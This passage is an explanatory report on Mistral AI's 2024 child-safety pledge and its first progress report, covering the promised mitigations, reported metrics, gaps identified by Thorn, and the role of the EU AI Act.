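# Mistral AI's Child-Safety Pledge of April 2024 and Its First Progress Report

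## What Mistral AI promised in April 2024

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text. It runs some of them on its own servers and offers them through a chat product and a developer platform. It releases others as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model on their own machine. On 23 April 2024, Mistral committed to a set of child-safety principles for generative AI, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, organised the effort with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that runs a network of people working on responsible technology.

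Thorn (2024) listed nine companies in its press release that day and left out Amazon. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) and OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2024), both published the same day, included it. In an updated version that July, Thorn (2024) counted ten companies for April and added an eleventh, the image-software maker Invoke.

The principles came out of a working group that started in July 2023, according to Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to the US standards agency NIST. The group's main product was a white paper, Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which sets out the principles and practical steps for carrying them out. People from the two nonprofits and seven companies wrote it, including Stability AI, Civitai and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Mistral was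 not one of these companies, so it signed up to a text that others had written.

### The harms and the definitions

Investigators already have to search an enormous number of files to find children in present danger. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child exploitation, received over 88 million files of abuse material and related content in 2022. Thorn put the number of suspected abuse files at more than 104 million for 2023. AI-generated images were a small but growing part of the problem in 2024, and an analyst may have to rule out each one before finding a real child.

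Thorn and its co-authors also described direct harm to children. Offenders use generative models to make new abuse material of past victims and to sexualise innocent photographs. Offenders also use the models to produce messages and images for grooming and sexual extortion, in larger amounts than one person could produce alone. Text models can also give advice on how to commit or hide abuse.

Three terms recur in the pledge, and Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, the page on which the company published its commitments, defines them all:

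- **CSAM**, child sexual abuse material, is a visual depiction (image or video) of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor.
- **AIG-CSAM** is CSAM that someone has made wholly or partly with generative AI. It includes generated elements added to an existing picture.
- **CSEM**, child sexual exploitation material, is the wider category. It takes in image, video and audio content that sexualises children, grooming text, sexual extortion text, advertising or solicitation of CSAM, and text that promotes sexual interest in children.

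The first two terms cover only pictures and video, so the pledge applies to a company whose models write text mostly through the third, CSEM. The white paper lists advice on how to commit abuse among the harms, but the definition of CSEM does not mention it.

### Three principles, nine sub-principles

Each principle covers one stage in the life of a model and has three parts.

Under *develop*, companies promise to keep CSAM and CSEM out of their training data, to stress-test models during development (red teaming), and to give generated images and video a reliable mark of origin. Removing illegal files from the training data is not enough, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two. The sub-principle therefore also covers the mix of lawful material. The law limits red teaming, since trying to generate AIG-CSAM may be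 a crime even for a tester. Thorn suggests testing for the component abilities separately and judging the risk from the results.

Under *deploy*, companies promise to combat abusive content and conduct in their services, assess models before hosting them, and give outside developers information about child safety. Under *maintain*, they promise to keep tools built for abuse off their platforms and out of their search results, invest in research, and continue fighting CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM on any of their services that could carry such material.

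### The second level of commitment

Companies could commit to the principles alone or also to the white paper's more detailed mitigations, according to *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report on the whole group (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). Meta's published statement fits the principles-only level. It reproduces the nine sub-principles, "to be applied as appropriate", and lists no mitigations.

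Mistral AI took the second level. After the principles, it writes that it is "also committing to the following mitigations" and lists 23: seven for development, seven for deployment and nine for maintenance. The list matches the white paper's 23 mitigations item for item, in the same order. Four of them are steps that Thorn assigns to search engines, social platforms or hosts of other people's models, such as delisting services that "nudify" photographs of children. Judging by this match, Mistral seems to have adopted the whole list instead of picking the items that suited its business.

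The wording gives Mistral some leeway on the principles, which it promises to "work towards implementing", while the mitigations follow the words "We will". The page is undated and has an unfilled placeholder for a Thorn resource near the end, so it does not show whether Mistral committed to the 23 items on 23 April or somewhat later. Promises that detailed did exist in April. Engadget's *The world's leading AI companies pledge to protect the safety of children* cites Rebecca Portnoff, who led the work at Thorn, as saying that some companies had already agreed to separate material involving children from adult content in their training data.

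Four of the 23 items bear most on Mistral's later record.

**Detecting abuse in inputs and outputs** means checking both what users type or upload and what the model sends back. Thorn limits this item to settings where the developer has direct access to the traffic. It rates the expected impact as significant and the scope as narrow, meaning a company can do the work without waiting for anyone else.

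**Detecting, removing and reporting CSAM and CSEM in training data.** The recommended tools are classifiers, which sort content into categories, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of verified CSAM. Removing and reporting are separate duties. Mistral's text commits it to report "any confirmed CSAM", so a company that discarded suspect files in bulk without confirming what they were would have a cleaner dataset but nothing to report.

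**Reassessing hosted models.** Mistral had been releasing models since 2023, before it made these promises. This item commits it to assess the models it still hosts for their potential to produce AIG-CSAM and CSEM, and to add mitigations where needed. The white paper has a stricter procedure, in which the developer takes a failing model down and restores it only after fixing it. If no fix is practical, the developer should offer the model only as a hosted service, so that nobody can download the weights.

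**A child-safety section in model cards.** A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its purpose, limits and safety measures. Thorn's sample questions cover what the developer did to detect CSAM in the data, whether anyone red-teamed the model, and what filters it has. Thorn rates the expected impact as incremental. This promise is the easiest of the four for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether the card has been published.

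### Reporting on progress

Every signatory agreed to publish its progress. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports for all of them, but *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) records that only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke accepted this. Mistral and the seven other companies chose annual reports. Mistral's first report therefore covers April 2024 to April 2025. It came out in October 2025, a year and a half after the pledge.

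For that first annual round, companies could answer a survey from Thorn or point to transparency reports they already published. Mistral answered the survey. Thorn did not audit the answers, and the pledge gave it no right to do so. The white paper mentions third-party audits under "further opportunities", a heading for ideas it presents as still immature or out of reach for smaller organisations.

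### Which promises survive a download

In the white paper, Thorn and its co-authors wrote that offenders who make new images of known victims work primarily with broadly shared models, which they fine-tune (train further) on existing abuse imagery. Shaunagh Downing, an engineer who reviewed the white paper, complained in CameraForensics' *How ‘Safety by Design’ principles aim to change the AI industry* (2024) that the field was stuck with harms from earlier open-source models that had never gone through the recommended safety assessments.

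The standard example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released image generator. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, which presents an analysis by Thorn, uses it to show how a model from well-intentioned builders can have CSAM in its training data, or how offenders can fine-tune it for abuse. Portnoff and Simpson note that in November 2024 it was still the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child abuse, even though later, safer models existed.

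So when an open-weight developer signs, it matters which of its promises still have an effect once other people run the model on their own computers. Thorn partly answers this by labelling most of the mitigations as relevant to open organisations, closed ones or both. The last column below is an inference from how each measure works.

| Promise on Mistral's list | White paper's label | After a download |
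|---|---|---|
| Keep CSAM and CSEM out of training data | Open and closed | Lasts, though a user can add such material through further training |
| Red-team the model and train it to behave more safely | Open and closed | Lasts at first; further training can weaken it |
| Detect abuse in inputs and outputs | Closed | Gone; the filters run on Mistral's servers |
| Enforce the rules, for example by closing accounts | Closed | Gone; a local user needs no account |
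| Show prevention messages to people who seek CSAM | Closed | Gone if a separate filter triggers them; lasts at first if the model itself has learned to give them |
| Release in phases and watch for abuse | Open and closed | Over; Mistral cannot see local use or call copies back |
| Reassess hosted models | Open | Changes what Mistral offers next and leaves existing copies as they are |

The effects of data filtering and safety training remain when a model's weights are copied, because both shape the parameters themselves. Thorn claims only that such measures make misuse "more difficult", and the fine-tuning of image models shows how a determined user can get past them. A text model trained to refuse certain requests can reasonably be expected to have the same weakness.

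Reassessing hosted models is one of the few items that Thorn labels for open organisations only, but it is weak once the weights are public, which is when an open developer would need it. Restricting a model to hosted access works if nobody has the weights yet, but if people have been downloading it for a year, the restriction mostly keeps new users away. The assessment before release therefore matters far more, because it is the last point at which the developer controls every copy. Mistral promised that assessment too, saying it would mitigate any problems "before hosting on our platforms". Its list omits the white paper's advice to withhold the weights of a model the developer cannot fix, although it refers readers to the white paper for detail.

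### How far Mistral stood out

Meta and Stability AI, which also released open weights, signed the pledge too. The white paper also names Google and OpenAI among its examples of companies that develop open-source technology. Press coverage did not focus on Mistral. The Independent's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* opened with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and TechTarget included Mistral in a list of names.

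Mistral put more in writing than Meta or Stability AI. Meta listed no mitigations. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists 20 but omits three that Mistral included: reassessing hosted models, removing known abuse models, and investing in tools that protect content from AI manipulation. The promise to remove known abuse models adds little, since it applies to companies that host other people's models, and Mistral told Thorn that it hosts none. Of the three, only the promise to reassess its own earlier models has clear consequences for an open-weight developer.

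Mistral also had less to account for on images than Stability AI did. It told Portnoff and Simpson that, in the first reporting period, it offered no models that generate images, video or audio and relied on another company, Black Forest Labs, for image generation. Its own models could not produce AIG-CSAM as the pledge defines it. Its direct risk came mainly from text, though people could upload images to its hosted models, and those who generated images through its service used a Black Forest Labs model, which the pledge did not cover.

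The white paper offers comparatively little guidance for developers of text models. Its scale for grading how readily a model produces abuse material applies only to images and video, and the test prompts that Thorn offers to share are for AIG-CSAM. Its advice on languages, however, closely fits a company like Mistral. It recommends that safeguards work in every language a model can produce, and that developers not offer a service in languages where they cannot protect their users.

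## What Mistral AI says it did in the first year

Mistral described its first year in answers to a survey by Thorn, which asked companies what they had done under each sub-principle and what figures they had to show the effect. Thorn followed up some answers with an interview, but Portnoff and Simpson do not say whether they interviewed Mistral. Thorn did not check the answers and does not guarantee that the data is accurate or complete. Thorn (2025) describes such reports as a way to inform the public and apply pressure where necessary. Thorn hopes that its separate work with standards bodies will make outside audits possible.

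Mistral accepted more scrutiny than most signatories. Companies that answered the survey could also let Thorn publish an analysis of the gaps between their answers and their commitments. Of the eight companies on the annual schedule, only Mistral has such an analysis. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have entries without one, and Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own documents. Mistral's analysis covers seven of the nine sub-principles. It omits the sourcing of training data, so the lack of a listed gap there does not mean that Thorn looked and found none.

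Thorn, which organised the pledge and assessed the answers, also sells a product in this field. Thorn's *How Safer's detection technology stops the spread of CSAM* (2020) introduces Safer as the nonprofit's first commercial product, a service that finds and reports CSAM for companies that host user content. Thorn counts 86 Safer customers and funds itself from donations and earned revenue. Mistral had used Safer's hash matching to check images people uploaded to its hosted models but had stopped by the time of the report.

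So Thorn was assessing a company that had stopped using Thorn's product, while recommending specialised detection tools of the kind it sells. The Mistral entries show little sign that this influenced the assessment. Portnoff and Simpson mention the change in one sentence and do not list it as a gap, although they list Invoke's lack of CSAM detection on uploads as one. Thorn also has a reason to be lenient, because the pledge is voluntary and it needs companies to keep taking part.

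Seven metrics appear under Mistral's name, one of them without a figure. All of them run from the date it joined the pledge.

| Metric | Mistral's answer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets audited and updated for CSAM and CSEM | 100% | Filtering for adult content |
| Newly hosted models assessed for CSEM before users get access | 100% | Whether an assessment took place, whatever the result |
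| Violating CSEM prompts detected | No figure | Mistral was still auditing its text content |
| CSAM detected in inputs | 0 | Material sent to the cloud-hosted models |
| User reports of CSAM or CSEM violations | 0 | Complaints that users chose to make |
| Reports to NCMEC for CSAM | 0 | Reports arising from the detections and complaints above |
| How often Mistral reviews its mitigations | Quarterly | Frequency, without findings |

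### Before training

Mistral told Portnoff and Simpson that it excludes public websites from its training data if their domains are known to be associated with illegal and problematic content. Classifiers built in-house then screen both text and images before the data goes into a training set. For images, the classifiers first remove everything that contains nudity, and Mistral does not analyse the content any further.

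Mistral says its reason is to minimise its team's exposure to sensitive material. Google's *Progress update* (2025) likewise says that better automation can spare human reviewers content that could cause psychological harm. Mistral also says it has detailed processes for handling exposure to CSAM, has trained its staff, and treats filtering as a continuous process for all its models.

A blanket rule against nudity helps by removing the adult content from the mix of lawful material that the pledge warns about. This matters less for Mistral than for an image generator, because Mistral's own models can read images but not generate them. Thorn wants companies to address the same problem in text, but Mistral does not describe how its classifiers treat sexual writing.

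Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that the 100% figure for audited datasets refers to Mistral's NSFW filtering ("not safe for work", the usual label for adult content). Such a filter can miss abuse material. CSAM often looks different from other images with nudity because the production quality may be low and the people who made it may have tried to hide where they were, so a classifier trained mainly on ordinary adult content may not recognise it. CSEM also includes pictures of clothed children in sexualised poses or settings, which a nudity filter is not designed to detect. In a blog post published with the progress report, Thorn summarises this as "NSFW ≠ CSAM" and calls for CSAM-specific tools and expert review.

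So the 100% means every dataset went through the filter. Mistral chose not to disclose how well its classifiers perform, so it is unknown how much abuse material the filter caught. Other companies did give such numbers. Metaphysic put the accuracy of its detector for sexual content at around 95%, and Civitai reported 75% to 80% for the models that scan its generated images.

Mistral also promised to report any confirmed CSAM. A filter that only detects nudity cannot tell an abuse image from a legal adult one, so if Mistral's description is complete, it could hardly confirm any CSAM among the images it discards unexamined. Neither Mistral nor Thorn says this; it is an inference from the method, though the metrics are consistent with it. Metaphysic gave counts of zero for both CSAM found in its datasets and the resulting reports to NCMEC, while Mistral's entry on training data gives neither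 count.

Concern for staff explains only part of this choice, because hash matching does not require anyone to look at a picture. Google runs hash matching and child-safety classifiers over its training data. In the first months of 2025 it found "a number of instances" of CSAM, removed them and reported them to NCMEC. Mistral could in principle run a hash check before its nudity filter without staff having to look at the images. The check would find only files already verified as CSAM, but those are the files a company can most readily report.

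Anthropic also relied on a general filter. Its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) says the company had begun to use an NSFW filter on images collected from the web and was still setting up hash matching for its training data. Unlike Mistral, Anthropic presented the filter as one part of an unfinished system.

### Before and during release

After training a model, Mistral runs automated evaluations for CSEM, using its own data and data from outside providers. It does this for both its text models and its multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Mistral told Portnoff and Simpson that its governance structure ensures a fix is in place before it releases a model with a known weakness. The fix may be further training or a change elsewhere in the system, such as a filter.

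Mistral describes its manual testing less consistently. In one entry it says it performs "systematic internal red teaming" for CSAM and child sexual exploitation. In another it says its current CSEM evaluations are automated and names further red teaming as a priority for 2025. Both statements can be true if staff do some manual testing and Mistral wants more. Mistral had not yet brought in outsiders for comprehensive red teaming. Thorn saw no gap between this work and the commitment on stress-testing.

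The second 100% in the table is the share of newly hosted models that Mistral assessed for their ability to produce CSEM before giving users access. This is better evidence than the dataset figure because it concerns the right kind of harm, but it does not show how many prompts Mistral used, how often a model complied, or whether any model failed. Google at least reported the scale of its testing, with more than 19,000 adversarial prompts and over 700,000 model responses evaluated in 2024. Those numbers do not show that Google's models are safe either, but they give some idea of the effort.

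On its own servers, Mistral typically releases a new model to 5% of users first, watches the metrics to check that it performs as expected, and gradually moves all traffic to it. The pledge asks for phased deployment with "monitoring for abuse in early stages", while Mistral's description mentions only live performance. Mistral may well watch for abuse too, but software companies also release updates this way to catch ordinary faults. Anthropic, by contrast, starts with employees, moves to selected customers, and only then opens the model to everyone. A group of known testers is less likely than a random 5% of the public to include people who intend to misuse the model.

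### While people use the models

Mistral runs another set of in-house classifiers on its hosted models to flag user prompts and uploaded images that break its rules. It withheld performance figures for these as well, and told Portnoff and Simpson only that it may treat content more conservatively at some stages of a model's life than at others.

Mistral had been more open with its customers about moderating text. In November 2024, it announced a text classifier for developers in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) and said the same system moderated Le Chat, its chat product. The classifier sorts text into nine categories. Mistral trained it particularly on 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, which partly follows Thorn's advice that safeguards should work in every language a model can produce. Mistral also published scores for each category from an internal test set. The scores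 combine precision (the share of flagged messages that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking messages that the classifier flags).

These are general scores and may not reveal much about child safety. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the documentation for a later version of the classifier, lists broad "Sexual" and "Criminal" categories but no separate category for sexual content about minors. Mistral may use more specific tools internally. But if Le Chat's moderation used the same categories during the reporting year, it would have grouped flagged sexual messages about children with adult erotica, and someone would have had to separate them before counting. That could explain why Mistral was still auditing its text content and had no count of violating prompts.

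This is the most important missing number, because Mistral's direct risk is mostly in text. Other companies' counts suggest it may not have been small. Invoke, whose hosted product generates images, detected 3,302 violating prompts and told Thorn that it had not expected people to try so often on a commercial service.

Mistral's rules prohibit any attempt to generate CSAM. Mistral says it reports all actual or suspected CSAM to law enforcement and closes the account of anyone who breaks the rule, but it gave no count of closed accounts. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) repeats these terms, though it took effect in November 2025, after the reporting year. The policy applies to products on Mistral's own platform and excludes the open-source models and anything that runs on a customer's or partner's infrastructure.

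Users can flag content in Le Chat, by email, through the developer platform, or in Mistral's communities on Discord and Reddit. No one reported a violation involving CSAM or CSEM. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because chatbot conversations are private and the person best placed to report abusive output is often the one who asked for it. Civitai received 13,156 such reports, but it runs a public site where strangers see one another's models and images.

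Mistral told Portnoff and Simpson that its strategies are "comprehensive" across its cloud and open-source offerings. That is hard to reconcile with the safeguards it describes, because it mentions the input classifiers only for its cloud service, and user reporting is the only safeguard in use that it names for the open-weight models.

Mistral relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation and Brave for web search. Black Forest Labs also provided tools that record each image's origin in its metadata using C2PA, a technical standard. Brave scans for CSAM with its own tools and through a contractor, ActiveFence, and blocks what it finds. Mistral also said it had detected no AIG-CSAM to date, but it had no system for detecting such material in its service's output, so it would probably have detected none even if users had generated some.

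### Zero detections

Mistral detected no CSAM in anything users sent to its hosted models, so it sent no reports to NCMEC. Anthropic detected and reported 859 images between 15 April 2024 and 31 March 2025, almost the same period. In 2024, Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM that people uploaded as prompts to its generative AI products. Anthropic and Google both found these files by hash matching.

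One explanation is that Mistral received far fewer images. The Decoder's *French AI company Mistral unveils Pixtral 12B, its first multimodal model* covered the launch in September 2024, and Mistral AI's *AI in abundance* (2024) announced on 17 September that Le Chat users could have the model read their images. On that timeline, people could show images to a Mistral model for only about seven months of the reporting year. Mistral probably also had fewer users, although it publishes an upper limit instead of a count. Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)?* puts its monthly users in the EU below 45 million.

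Whether finding zero is surprising depends on how many images Mistral's users uploaded. Suppose they uploaded known abuse images at the same rate as Anthropic's users. With a hundredth of Anthropic's uploads, Mistral should have found roughly eight or nine, so zero would be surprising. With a thousandth, it should have found fewer than one. In either case, zero is more likely if a handful of users account for most of these images.

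The second explanation is that Mistral's detection worked differently. Hash matching definitively identifies known files, while a classifier produces a score, and a person or another system must then decide whether a flagged image is CSAM or merely breaks the rules on sexual content. If Mistral's system blocked such uploads as rule violations and went no further, it could have stopped abuse images without recording any as CSAM. The detection method can make a large difference. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic submitted to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for material not on any list. A company using only a classifier would also catch some known files, but its detection would depend entirely on how good the classifier was.

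Mistral used hash matching for part of its history, which is some evidence for low volume. It used Safer on images sent to its hosted models, presumably after those models began to accept images in September 2024. It was therefore probably running much the same kind of check as Anthropic and Google for some of the seven months, and it found nothing. Mistral does not say when it stopped using Safer.

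People who want to misuse AI in this way may also have gone elsewhere. Nothing Mistral submitted distinguishes this explanation from the other two. A count of uploaded images would help, as would the share of known abuse images that its classifier catches in a lawful test. Mistral gave neither figure, so the reported zero means only that it confirmed no cases.

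## What the report lists as not yet done

Thorn compared Mistral's survey answers with its commitments and listed nine gaps under the heading "Not Yet Implemented". Both the list and the claims in Mistral's favour rest on the company's own account, but the list is easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent failings. Portnoff and Simpson group the gaps by sub-principle, so the second column below is an inference that matches each gap to the closest wording in Mistral's published pledge.

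| Not yet done | Closest promise | Mistral's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect AIG-CSAM and CSEM in the output of cloud-hosted models | Detect abusive content in inputs and outputs | None given |
| Build prevention or deterrence into open-weight models | Include prevention messages for people who seek CSAM | None given |
| Assess hosted models that it had never assessed | Retroactively assess hosted models | Awaiting details of the EU AI Act |
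| Confirm what safeguards Black Forest Labs has, and whether they work | Host other companies' models responsibly | Awaiting details of the EU AI Act |
| Check that C2PA holds up against deliberate misuse | Use provenance methods that address adversarial misuse | Awaiting details of the EU AI Act |
| Add a child-safety section to model cards | The same, in almost the same words | Awaiting details of the EU AI Act |
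| Combat the use of AI agents to harm children | Combat fraudulent uses of generative AI to sexually harm children | None given |
| Combat the use of code generation to build abuse models or "nudify" services | Combat AIG-CSAM and fraudulent uses of generative AI | None given |
| Stop users from teaching its models to produce abuse material through its fine-tuning service | Prevent CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM on its platforms | None given |

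The report lists nine items that Mistral has not yet done, the most for any of the four companies with a gap analysis. Civitai has eight, Invoke six and Metaphysic three. The ranking means little, because Mistral offers more kinds of product than the other three and more of the pledge applies to it.

### Screening what the models write

Mistral screened prompts and uploads but not the model's replies. An input check can miss an abusive request when a user spreads it over many messages, uses coded terms, or leaves out the detail that would make it obviously abusive, such as a character's age. The model may supply that detail itself. In such cases the prompt looks acceptable and the harm is visible only in the reply.

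Safety training helps because the model may refuse a prompt that the input classifier misses. If it doesn't refuse, the abusive text reaches the user and Mistral never finds out. An output check would stop some of these responses and identify prompts that the input classifier had missed, which are hard to find any other way.

Civitai's figures suggest that some material gets past input screening. Civitai detected 338,292 violating prompts and still found 191 instances of AIG-CSAM in the output of its hosted models. It is unclear how many of the 191 came from prompts the filter missed, and Civitai's models generate images, so the ratio cannot be applied to Mistral.

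Output screening adds computing and delay to every reply, and it will sometimes block legitimate writing, such as a survivor's account or advice for parents. Several competitors screen outputs despite these drawbacks. Meta told Portnoff and Simpson that it runs detection on responses from its cloud-hosted models before users see them. OpenAI reports blocking abusive images, video and text in its outputs, and Anthropic runs safety classifiers on both prompts and replies. Invoke has the same gap as Mistral for its hosted image service.

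Mistral's tools for customers also focus on inputs. In its documentation for a 2026 moderation model, Mistral AI recommends "custom guardrails", which check requests before they reach the model but do not check replies. Developers can check replies by sending them to a separate moderation service. These tools are for customers' own applications, so the documentation does not show what Mistral does in Le Chat.

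### Prevention that travels with the weights

Mistral's filters and account closures do not apply to a downloaded model, so any deterrent has to be built into the weights. This makes the missing prevention measures the most serious gap on the list for an open-weight developer.

As an example of a modest remedy, Thorn suggests fine-tuning the model to answer an abusive request with a prevention message, which can warn the user or point to a programme that helps people stop. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to do this when it detects possible solicitation of CSAM, but Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. If the weights are released, a determined user could train the behaviour away. Others would lack the skill or patience to do so, and a message at the moment of the request might reach someone who is still undecided. It is unknown how many people such messages would deter.

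For its open models, Mistral relies on user reporting, which does little when someone runs a model alone on their own computer. Invoke, which has a similar gap in its open-source software, told Portnoff and Simpson that people use its open release "in ways it cannot fully control".

In a blog post published with the progress report, Portnoff and Simpson argue that companies releasing open weights must carry over the safeguards they apply to closed systems, such as cleaning the training data, user reporting and documented misuse testing. This demand is practical because a developer can do all three for a model it no longer controls. Portnoff and Simpson also want these companies to invest in safeguards that can withstand tampering after release. Mistral reported doing all of this except documenting its tests in public.

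### What a model card would tell a developer

A developer might try a Mistral model on the company's hosted service, see it refuse abusive requests, and download the weights to build a product. The developer cannot tell whether the model itself refused or a classifier on Mistral's servers blocked the requests. A good child-safety section would explain this, along with whether the training data went through a CSAM check or only a nudity filter, which languages and kinds of request Mistral tested, and what protection the developer still has to add.

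Sites that host models could also use this information. Portnoff and Simpson suggest that a host that can't test a model directly could ask how its developer cleaned the data, and reject the model if the answers are vague or appear false.

Civitai, which also lacks a child-safety section, worries that such details could guide offenders to the models with the weakest safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but a developer can describe its tests without publishing the prompts that got past the safeguards.

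Anthropic reports that it added a child-safety section to its model cards during the year. Metaphysic says all its models and datasets have a card with the information Thorn recommends. But nobody outside Metaphysic can use its models directly, and nobody can download Anthropic's. So this documentation is least needed for the models of the two signatories that report it. Google described its model cards and Meta described its developer guide, but neither mentioned a child-safety section.

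### Suppliers, agents and fine-tuning

Mistral had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to stop its image models from producing abuse material. Mistral says it hosts no third-party models, so the promise on hosting only loosely applies here, but its users still received images from Black Forest Labs' models. Metaphysic says it assesses every outside model before using it.

The provenance gap is common because anyone can strip C2PA metadata from an image file. Thorn lists essentially the same gap for all four companies it analysed, so it reflects the state of the technology more than a failing specific to Mistral. Google requires its products that generate images, video or audio to use a sturdier method, such as its SynthID watermarking system. Meta adds invisible watermarks but concedes that people may be able to remove them.

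AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, are a newer problem. Thorn fears that offenders could use them to build relationships with children quickly or to automate sexual extortion. It cites indirect evidence, a case of agents running political influence operations. Another worry is that people will use code generation to build "nudify" services or models made for abuse. Portnoff and Simpson see no meaningful safeguards against either kind of misuse across the industry. The pledge does not mention agents or code, so these two gaps are the weakest grounds for saying Mistral broke a promise.

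The fine-tuning gap is harder to excuse, because users upload their data to Mistral, which could inspect it. Civitai checks every dataset that users upload for training and found 74 instances of CSAM. Mistral would probably find fewer, because Civitai's users train image models. Thorn suggests hash matching, but that would not catch a text dataset of grooming conversations. Mistral would need a text classifier to detect those.

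### Where Thorn listed no gap

Thorn did not count Mistral's lack of comprehensive external red teaming as a gap in its stress testing, because the pledge calls for structured testing but does not require outside testers. Thorn also found no gap in Mistral's investment in research.

Thorn's analysis of Mistral leaves out access to harmful tools as well as training data, so the lack of a listed gap in either area doesn't show that Mistral kept its commitments there. Mistral promised to remove from search results services that "nudify" images of children. The only search safeguard it described is Brave's scanning for CSAM, which would miss a site that offers to "nudify" photographs but displays no CSAM. OpenAI says it keeps such sites out of ChatGPT's search results. Mistral reported no comparable step, so this is probably a tenth gap.

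### Waiting for the EU AI Act

Mistral cited the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, when discussing evaluation, provenance, the assessment of hosted models, and model cards. For the last three, it said it was waiting for the law's final details.

Some of those details came in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and lists Mistral and Black Forest Labs as signatories.

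The Code's duties depend heavily on the type of model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest apply only to the most advanced models, which are classed as having "systemic risk". The rules on marking AI-generated content come from the AI Act itself. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) give the dates for those rules.

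| What Mistral was waiting on | What the rules require | From when | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating new models | Risk assessment and testing, for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| Assessing older models | The same duties, for the same class | By 2 August 2027 for models released before August 2025 | As above |
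| Provenance | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The marks travel with the content |
| Model cards | Technical documentation, except for free, open-source models without systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | On request to regulators and developers; publication only encouraged |

Mistral told Thorn that the Act makes model assessment a legal requirement. But the Code's detailed duty to evaluate models covers only those with systemic risk, so the law may never require Mistral to test its smaller open models for CSEM. For older models with systemic risk, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply, more than three years after the pledge.

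The argument is weakest for model cards. The Code encourages publication but doesn't require it, and it exempts many of the open models whose users would benefit most. Developers who build on a non-exempt model can request its documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days. But the general documentation form described by artificialintelligenceact.eu has no child-safety heading, so Mistral had no assurance that the law would provide the format it was waiting for.

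Portnoff and Simpson say that Thorn's input helped get CSAM into the Code, both in the documentation of training data and as a systemic risk. The Code does list CSAM among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should consider, but not among the four that they must always treat as systemic: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

There is still a sensible case for waiting. The Code was unfinished when Mistral's reporting year ended in April 2025, so a company that designed its own evaluations and documents might have had to redo them a few months later. Using one process for both the pledge and the law would also take less work than using two, and the European Commission says that following the Code reduces administrative work.

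But Mistral's pledge listed the model-card section and the assessment of hosted models under "We will", with no mention of future regulation. The Code had been out for three months when Thorn published the report in October 2025. Anthropic signed the same Code and had already added child safety to its model cards. Mistral could also have asked Black Forest Labs about its safeguards before the law was finished. Mistral gave no reason for the two most consequential gaps, output detection and prevention in open models.

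### The ban that took effect in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a much more direct rule, a ban on AI-generated CSAM and on sexual or intimate content made without the consent of the person shown (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

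When EU negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reported that it would cover both products built for abuse and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such content. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

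This gives legal weight to some of what Thorn had listed. A chat product that generates images, as Le Chat did during the reporting year, now needs reasonable protection against AIG-CSAM even if another company supplies the image model. Screening the images would be one way to provide it, though apparently not the only one. The ban offers much less protection against abusive text. Grooming and extortion messages fall outside it because it takes its definition of abuse material from a 2011 EU directive that covers visual depictions and live performances. The ban also applies to AI systems, a term that plainly includes Le Chat but less clearly includes downloadable weights.

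Mistral could not have been waiting for this rule when it answered Thorn's survey. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The EU's member states added it in March 2026.

### Shieldstral and later model cards

In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier that could help with output detection. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes it as an open-weight model that checks text and images against a policy written in plain language. A developer asks a yes-or-no question about a prompt, a reply or an image, and the model scores how likely the answer is to be yes. The developer can therefore ask specifically about sexual content involving children, which has no separate category in Mistral's moderation service.

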